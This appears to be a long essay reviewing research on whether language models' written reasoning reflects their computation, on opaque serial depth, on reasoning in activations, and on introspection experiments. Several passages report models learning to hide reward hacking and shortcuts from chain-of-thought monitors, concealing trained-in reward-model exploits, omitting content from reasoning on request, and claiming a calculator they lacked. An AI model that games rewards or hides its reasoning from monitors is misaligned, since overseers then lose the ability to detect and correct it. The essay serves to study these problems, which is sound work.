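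Evans believed that people notice the matching cards first and reason afterwards. A model could similarly choose an answer within its activations and then write reasoning that leads to it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this by measuring the probability that a model gave to each option before it wrote anything. When Mistral-7B, a small model, strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question, it tended to write shorter reasoning that supported this answer and said less about why the others were wrong. It got 71.1% of the common-sense questions right without reasoning and 69.0% with it, but on algebra problems reasoning raised its score from 21.7% to 34.3%. The link between how strongly the model favoured an answer and how it reasoned is a correlation, and easy questions may need less discussion.

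In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tracked a model's answer throughout its written reasoning. The researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's activations which option the model will eventually choose. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and they asked another language model to guess the answer from the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer but a reader cannot, the activations contain information that the text has not yet revealed.

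The researchers tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the beginning, while the language model reading the text lagged behind. On one history question, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went over each option several times, although the probe had already predicted an answer with high confidence before the reasoning began. On harder, multi-step questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. On one Python question, the model's reasoning first favoured option B and then identified a rule change, and the probe's prediction shifted sharply to C at the same point.

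Goodfire calls the extra reasoning on easy questions performative, but says it is not accusing the models of deception. In some of this text, the model may be genuinely checking an answer it already favours, even if the check changes nothing. The extra reasoning does seem to change little. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model wrote 68% less on the easier questions and kept 96.7% of its accuracy. On the harder ones, it wrote 33% less and lost no accuracy.

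Words such as "Wait" were twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But a particular "Wait" did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so it is not reliable evidence that the model changed its mind at that moment.

### Which written steps matter

To understand how a model solved a problem, a reader has to know which steps it relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify those steps. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each,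 choosing which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question did not help.

One question shows why the task was so hard. The problem concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without this remark the model wrote a different sentence next. A sensible reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint, but the model could do without it because the length was also in the problem.

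The test therefore measures what determines the next sentence, which is not quite the same as what determines the answer. A remark such as "let me break this down" could change the order of the steps without changing the result. The finding still matters for anyone who assumes that each sentence in the text follows from the last. People also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%).

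Other researchers have tested how much the written steps affect the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematical questions. Such results may underestimate how much a model uses its steps, since it can often work out a deleted step again. They can also overestimate it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, deleting a step can produce text unlike anything the model would write, and the model may change its answer for that reason alone.

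Researchers can also check whether the written steps would justify the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses invented word problems for which a computer program can check every step. In one, the solver must calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees there and the number of organs in each manatee. The researchers trained small models from scratch on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems. On the longest, with 23 operations, the models answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of these correct answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of the invalid solutions had no mistakes in arithmetic or form and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities.

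Some of these failures are minor. A solution counts as invalid if it takes the number 21 from the wrong quantity, even if the right quantity is also 21. There were also only 23 possible answers, so a model could sometimes be right by luck.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained some models on problems paired with solutions to different problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, yet they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mainly because they did well on the short ones. On longer problems, they did little better than they would have by always answering zero. So these models could write irrelevant text and still answer correctly if the problem was easy enough.

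Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid solution could be an accurate record of invalid reasoning, or the model could have reasoned soundly in its activations but written something else. Their models were also thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and were trained only on these problems. The results show that a correct answer does not guarantee a correct derivation, even when a model was trained only on correct derivations.

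### Training that changes the words

If developers penalise written reasoning that reveals cheating, the model may learn to stop writing about the cheating but carry on doing it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which the chain of thought at first helped to expose models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored. When the researchers added a check on the chain of thought to the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

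In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 13, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

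Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose activations still showed the hidden cause of its behaviour. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, such as a tendency to give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem. They had also penalised it for mentioning these biases, and it did not disclose them when asked. But Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases active in all 100 short conversations they tested. Suppressing such features reduced the probability that the model would begin one of these extra verses from about 48% to about 12%.

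People also learn which reasons to keep to themselves, and Cushman's critics think people rationalise largely to protect their reputations. A model's written reasoning can stop matching its behaviour even if the model has no reputation to protect and no intention to deceive, because this kind of training can reward the words without affecting the behaviour. Faithfulness therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

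### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They worry about how people use chains of thought. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers on the subject and found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text describes the model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

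Besides hint tests, they point to silent corrections. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 two lines later without comment, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps. They also argue that the design of language models makes faithful reasoning difficult, since a model can pursue several routes to an answer at once while a text can follow only one. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because their own definition allows a faithful text to leave out many internal calculations. Parallel routes make the text unfaithful only when it omits one that decided the answer.

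The strongest case for trusting written reasoning applies to tasks that require it because the calculation is too long for a model to complete within its activations. The model has to use the text to reach its answer, so at least some of the written steps must affect the result. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor in such tasks. Goodfire's results fit this view, since the text and the activations changed together on the harder questions. Barez and colleagues accept much of this view. They recommend judging faithfulness task by task and would keep using chains of thought to monitor models, provided that researchers also check them by other means.

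Written reasoning can still be incomplete when a task is difficult. A model may need every line of a long calculation and still not mention the leaked answer it was working toward. Difficulty also does not help if the model cannot do the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, and without a hint it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The written steps are probably most informative when the model can solve a problem only by writing them out.

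The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, one of Puduppully's co-authors, doubts that the words mean much even then. He told Quanta Magazine that they work like the mumbling people do to jog their memory, which can help whatever the words are. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Results from the models that learned from the wrong solutions partly support Kambhampati's view, but those models failed on long problems. Kambhampati also has to explain why a line about avoiding Lincoln makes a model avoid Lincoln. If the meaning of the words didn't matter, the answers should not have changed in the direction the words suggested.

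Even reasoning that faithfully describes how a model reached its answer is useful only if a reader can judge it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on finding security flaws in computer code. In one model, suppressing the activity associated with identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for suppressing random activity. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model used. A jury of other language models, given the correct answer, then graded the reasoning. Its grades for this model were right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time.

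Li and colleagues conclude that researchers need separate evidence that a text reflects the model's computation and that a monitor can use the text. Their other experiment supports this conclusion. A monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence about the reasoning.

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the original reasoning of their leading models, and that OpenAI released a rewritten summary with a celebrated mathematical proof in 2026. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove doubts and changes of direction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Readers who want to judge whether the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer must therefore first trust that the summary matches the original.

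## When a language model has to write its steps down

If a task needs more sequential steps than a model can complete in one forward pass, the model's written steps must be part of its computation. The number of steps it can complete in one pass depends on the model and, less obviously, on whether each step really needs the result of the one before.

### A trail of numbered boxes

Suppose ten numbered boxes each contain a slip with the number of another box. A woman starts at box 3 and wants to know which box she will reach after eight moves. Following the slips takes her through boxes 3, 1, 6, 4, 7, 10, 5, 2 and 9. She cannot skip ahead, because she has to read the slip in each box to learn which one comes next.

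A language model with the list of slips in its prompt can look up box 3 in one layer, and a later layer can use the result to look up box 1. Making eight moves this way takes at least eight layers, and making a few hundred takes more layers than most models have. If the model writes "1" instead, the next forward pass can start from there and needs only one more lookup. The number of moves is then limited by how much text the model can write.

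But there is a shortcut. The first row below shows which slip is in each box, and you get each later row by applying the row above it twice.

| Starting box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 6 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| After two | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After four | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
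| After eight | 8 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

For example, two moves from box 3 lead to box 6, and two moves from box 6 lead to box 7, so four moves from box 3 lead to box 7. Three rounds of doubling are enough for eight moves, and ten rounds for 1,024. A person would find this wasteful, because it also works out the answer for nine other boxes. But a neural network can do many calculations in parallel and only a limited number in succession, so the method may suit it. The number of steps in a person's solution is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a model must take in succession. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, without carrying.

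The shortcut is impractical for some tasks. If each slip also had an instruction for the woman to swap the slips in two other boxes, the table would need an entry for every arrangement of the slips, and ten slips have more than three million arrangements. Writing down the positions of the slips after each move would be far easier.

### What the theory proves

Theorists have studied what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute when its number of layers stays fixed as its input gets longer. They compare it with a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and OR. The circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

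The results depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. In this table, *n* is the length of the input, and a threshold gate is one that can count, for example by checking whether at least half of its inputs are 1.

| What the model does | Bits per number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | Fixed | Can solve only what fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can (the class AC⁰) |
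| Answers at once | Proportional to log *n* | Can solve only what fixed-depth circuits can when they also have threshold gates (TC⁰) |
| Writes *T* tokens first | Fixed | Can solve anything that a circuit with *T* gates can |
| Writes a number of tokens polynomial in *n* | Proportional to log *n* | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved the two results for a fixed number of bits in 2024. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the other two in 2023 and 2024. In the first two rows, the circuit's size can grow only polynomially with *n*, which rules out a giant table of ready-made answers. The third row assumes that the number of activations per token grows in proportion to log *n* and that the weights can differ for each input length.

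In the third result, the model writes the output of one gate per token. To compute the next gate, it looks up that gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written, which takes only a few layers. The circuit can be any depth because each forward pass handles a single gate.

The limits on answering at once can be tight. Circuits of the first kind cannot determine whether a long row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, although a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each digit could do so easily. Circuits of the second kind can count, so they can do this task, but theorists widely believe that they cannot follow arbitrarily long trails through ever more boxes.

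These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so we cannot use them to determine whether a particular model with 60 layers can follow eight moves, or 80. They are also about which weights could exist, and training may never find those weights. But they help explain why meaningless dots are a poor substitute for written steps. Dots give a model extra forward passes for parallel calculations, but because every dot is the same, none can carry a result back to the bottom layer.

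### Counting the operations between words

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which can be calculated for an actual model. It is the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between one readable output and the next. They count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, rather than layers, which would be easier to count but are not clearly defined. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the totals.

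They work through a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer performs two operations in sequence: it multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. Each unit in the second layer needs four: one to multiply its four inputs by weights, two to add the products in pairs, and one to replace a negative result with zero. The output needs three because it only multiplies and adds. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

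For the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the same method gives 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only eight operations. Writing a longer chain of thought hardly raises the count, because it restarts at each token.

The count depends heavily on what is accepted as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it becomes text, instead of writing one token at a time. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens, weighted by probability. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's depth with and without treating these lists as readable, and compared it with the depth of the Gemma 4 model it is based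 on.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between rounds are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The largest figure is based on 48 rounds of revision, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. To find out whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues reduced each list of numbers to its eight most probable tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Most of the more probable tokens were guesses at the final text at or near that position, so the smaller figure seems fairer for this model.

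None of these figures measures how much a model reasons. An upper bound of 21,235 means only that no chain of operations between two tokens has to be longer than that. Much of such a chain is adding up long lists of numbers, so it isn't comparable to opening 21,235 boxes. A much shorter circuit might also do the same job, as doubling does for the boxes, but checking every possible circuit is impractical. Gemma 4 31B is a larger model with a bound of only 13,750, but that doesn't mean it can reason less. A low bound is more informative than a high one because it rules out long hidden chains of reasoning.

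### A stricter rule for what is readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a more definite rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Under their rule, an output counts as a readable step only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating things people can understand, such as text, code or images. The output must consist of tokens that got their meaning from that training, and developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

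For a standard transformer with *L* layers, activation lists of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximate depth as

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. By this measure, no open-source model that reasons in words exceeds 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

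Under the new rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth because its lists of numbers did not get their meaning from text. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often translate the lists, but expect translation to work less well in larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for models with other designs or training. The two groups disagree more about whether a successful translation today should count than about this model.

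The rule treats a chain of thought as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish, so that developers can calculate the depth before they train a model. A low depth therefore shows that intermediate results have to pass through written tokens, but not that anyone can understand them. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect words to keep roughly their usual meanings because pretraining teaches models to use them as people do. This argument becomes weaker the more that later training rewards only correct answers.

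### Models that reason in activations

Developers can also let a model reason without words. In latent chain of thought, the software feeds the top layer's activations from each forward pass into the next pass instead of having the model pick a token, and the model uses words only for its answer. A result can then return to the bottom layer without anyone being able to read it. A thousand such steps make the opaque serial depth about a thousand times that of a single pass.

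In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared two methods of this kind, CODI and SIM-CoT, with written reasoning. All the models were versions of a small Llama model with about a billion weights. One of the arithmetic problems asks how long John will take to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. The model with written steps had learned to write only 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60, because keeping the surrounding sentences lowers performance.

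| How the model reasons | School arithmetic problems | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| In activations (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| In activations (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| In written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |

On arithmetic, reasoning in activations brought most of the benefit of writing the steps down. On the common-sense questions, the model did best when it answered immediately, so it didn't need to write any steps. The results come from one small model and do not show that the method would work as well in a leading one.

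They do suggest that the arithmetic requires a way to use one result in the next step, and that this need not be a word or even a digit. Kean and colleagues made a similar suggestion about people. Words still played a part in training, because in both methods the model learns from a version of itself that writes its steps out. SIM-CoT also trains a second program to recover each written step from the matching activations. This training loosely resembles Vygotsky's idea that children first talk to themselves aloud and later do so silently.

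Losing the text also matters less for some purposes than one might expect. Ferreira and colleagues trained models to rely on a hint in the question and then tried to detect when they did. Examining the activations at the answer was the most reliable method across the models, whether or not the model had written any steps.

### How much models now do without writing

Even models that still reason in words are becoming less dependent on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute report that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

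One of these properties is the need to write. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports figures from the institute's tests in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on whether AI has learned mental arithmetic. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and don't show how many dependent steps a problem needs, since a student may spend half an hour looking for an idea that makes the rest of the solution short.

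In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps. Some changes to a model's design also improved this kind of reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. It is *e* raised to the average value of −ln *p*, the penalty used in pretraining, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and reasoning without written steps.

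A model can improve in this way without becoming deeper. Training can teach it to fit several steps into one pass, to find shortcuts like doubling, or to remember results it once had to work out. Extra depth may also have contributed to Astra's result. According to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its text through some of its layers several times before it writes a token. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. We cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting correct answers alone.

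Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reports that when the institute's researchers told models to leave certain content out, recent models did so more successfully than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers asked for the omissions, the result does not show how often models leave things out unprompted. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

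Whether a model needs to write its steps down depends on the model as well as the task. A small model may have to write 340 and 68 before it can multiply 17 by 24, while a larger one could produce 408 in a single pass and still write the same two steps when asked to show its working. Researchers can check by making the model answer immediately. If it still gets 408, it did not need the written steps, although it may have used them when it wrote them.

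## Whether language models can report their own internal states

If a model multiplies 17 by 24 in a single forward pass, it writes no steps for us to read. We can ask how it got 408, but its answer may not describe what it computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it hadn't carried anything. One false account doesn't show that models have no access to their own activations, just as the stocking study didn't show that people never know why they chose something. Researchers have since tested models more directly, mostly by creating an internal state themselves and then asking the model about it.

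### What a report has to satisfy

A model's report counts as introspection only if it is accurate. The state it describes must also cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Finally, the report must not rest on evidence available to others, a requirement called privileged access.

A report can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A model's report that it is a neural network is correct, but developers trained the model to output it, and the report would be the same whatever the model's activations were at the time. A model may also correctly describe the tone of a paragraph it has just written, but anyone who reads the paragraph can do the same.

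Comșa and Shanahan defined introspection as an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that this definition is too easy to meet without privileged access. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Song's group proposed that a self-report should be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same computation or less. This is close to the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people.

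One popular test doesn't establish that a model can read its own activations, because the correct answers can be predicted from the text alone. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, but Singh and colleagues found that simple probes did as well or better with access only to the input words, as the model represents them before its first layer.

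### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues compared models with onlookers, much as psychologists had done with people. They trained one model to predict its own response to a prompt without responding, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from examples of the first model's responses. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that each model predicted its own responses better than other models could.

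The models may have predicted their own answers by simulating themselves, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model asked whether its answer to "Name a mountain" would have a vowel as its second letter could produce "Everest" in its activations and check whether v is a vowel. Outsiders cannot do this without running the same model, so the access is privileged, but it reveals only what the model would say, not why.

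Song and colleagues also tested models' judgements about language. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports that they found models' advantage in reporting on themselves came largely from similarity between models. A model's answers may fit its own behaviour best simply because no other model is exactly like it. In that case, a very similar model's answers would fit almost as well, and the fit would not depend on privileged access.

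### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues asked models about the causes of their choices rather than the choices themselves. Their method resembles the one used in the study of people choosing homes, and Adam Morris worked on both studies. They invented 100 tasks in which the model chose on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth buying a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. A negative weight on ceiling height would mean that Macbeth disliked high ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

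After training, the weights the models used in new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, and they could not guess the weights from common sense because the weights were random.

| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the trained models' choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
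|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, which had not learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after also practising on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The results are not far below the 0.80 and 0.86 that people reached with homes. The training also improved reports of preferences that the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This improvement is harder to interpret because the models could use common sense to guess fairly well which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and the training may simply have taught them to use the scale properly.

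Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. While learning to choose as Macbeth does, the models may also have learned a description of Macbeth, as a reader does from a play. That description would be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choices.

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models for signs of that process. They trained models from the open Qwen3 family on similar characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn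 to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth.

The researchers then removed the effects of training from one layer after another. The later version of the large model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early version had. They suspect that the parts of a model that put things into words can use a preference only if the model stores it early enough. Consistent with this, a model with 14 billion weights reported much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

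They also built 32 pairs of models in which both members chose well but only one reported accurately. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity between the parts of a model that mattered for choosing and the parts that mattered for reporting averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that at least some accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. The two groups' scores overlap, so a model's score cannot show whether it reports accurately. An accurate model with a low score may produce its correct reports through a different process.

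Other researchers got much worse results in 2026 when they asked models to explain moves in a game. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve several tasks in a single forward pass, including chess puzzles and an invented board game. In the invented game, a piece could capture only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. The models' play improved with training, but their explanations did not. A typical wrong explanation was that the square between the two pieces had to be hot. Even correct explanations could be guesses. In a task that required adding two numbers from a table, a model often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed the rule about as often before training.

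These results may not conflict with those on weights. Both models were smaller than the Qwen model that reported accurately, and the researchers had trained them very narrowly. The questions also differed in difficulty. A model asked for Macbeth's weights receives the names of the five attributes and has to supply only numbers, and people choosing homes were also given the attributes. But a model asked for the rules of a game has to find the relevant ideas itself.

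### Injecting a concept

A preference that a model has learned is a lasting disposition. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a way to test whether models can report a momentary state, called concept injection. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record a model's activations at one layer while it reads about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations for neutral text. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread.
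2. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. They ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. In the injection trials, they multiply the list by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations at that layer.
4. Another language model scores whether the reply claims to detect something and, separately, whether it names the right concept.

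For example, if the first two activations were 0.9 and 0.2 for bread and 0.3 and 0.4 for neutral text, the differences would be 0.6 and −0.2. At a strength of 4, the researchers would add 2.4 to the first activation and subtract 0.8 from the second. Real lists of activations contain thousands of numbers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept researchers had injected about 20% of the time, and almost never claimed to detect one when none had been injected. The model reads the same words whether or not the researchers inject a concept, so nobody could detect or name it from the text alone.

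A model can correctly name an injected concept without having noticed anything, because adding the activations for bread makes it more likely to mention bread in any context. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. They consider detecting that someone has tampered with the network a better test, because the concept of bread has nothing to do with tampering.

However, injection might simply make a model say yes. Godet (2025) found that in one model, it raised the probability of "yes" about as much for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for this bias in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. They found little of it for plain factual questions, but more for questions that resembled the one about injected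 thoughts. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself.

Layer 30 was not one of these, but even there, a strong injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so bias does not explain the whole effect. Neither model gave a false alarm without an injection, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. A model with a 5% false alarm rate would give none in 30 trials about a fifth of the time.

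### Noticing something without knowing what it is

The models in this experiment often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named no more than 13.9% correctly. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. If Qwen had partly identified the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "flour" for "bread".

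Lederman and Mahowald found two other signs that detection and naming are separate. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong guesses. With injection at layer 35, they appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses, and that it names the right concept only when the continuing injection pushes it toward that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal is followed by a made-up explanation.

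Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that more of the content survives. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces in its stored activations. With the most helpful prompt, the model correctly picked programming from a list of nine concepts 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but it never picked cats or bread. These percentages were measured at a layer near the end of the network, not from the model's final answers. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection may leave a concept more probable, so the model could pick it from a list without recognising that it was injected.

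### Why models usually say no

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the model's activations contained information missing from its answers. When asked whether someone had injected a concept, the model almost always said no, and an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers calculated what the model would have answered from its intermediate layers, an injection made "yes" far more probable around layer 60 of 64, an effect that faded over the last few layers. Adding a document about how a model might detect injections raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, with a false alarm rate of only 0.8%.

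The prompt's wording affected the results in ways that are hard to explain. When the researchers asked a vaguer question, meaningless filler text helped more than the document did. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect injections.

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it, with different concepts activating different features. Together, these features suppress a set of later ones, called gates, that promote the answer "No". The model answers no by default and yes only if the earlier features suppress the gates enough. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from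 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the model.

This mechanism develops during training after pretraining. With pretraining alone, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. To find which later stage mattered, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. Training it to imitate good replies did not help. It began to tell whether there was an injection only after preference training, in which developers show a model two replies to the same request and train it to favour the better one. The subject of the replies made little difference, so the model did not need examples of introspection.

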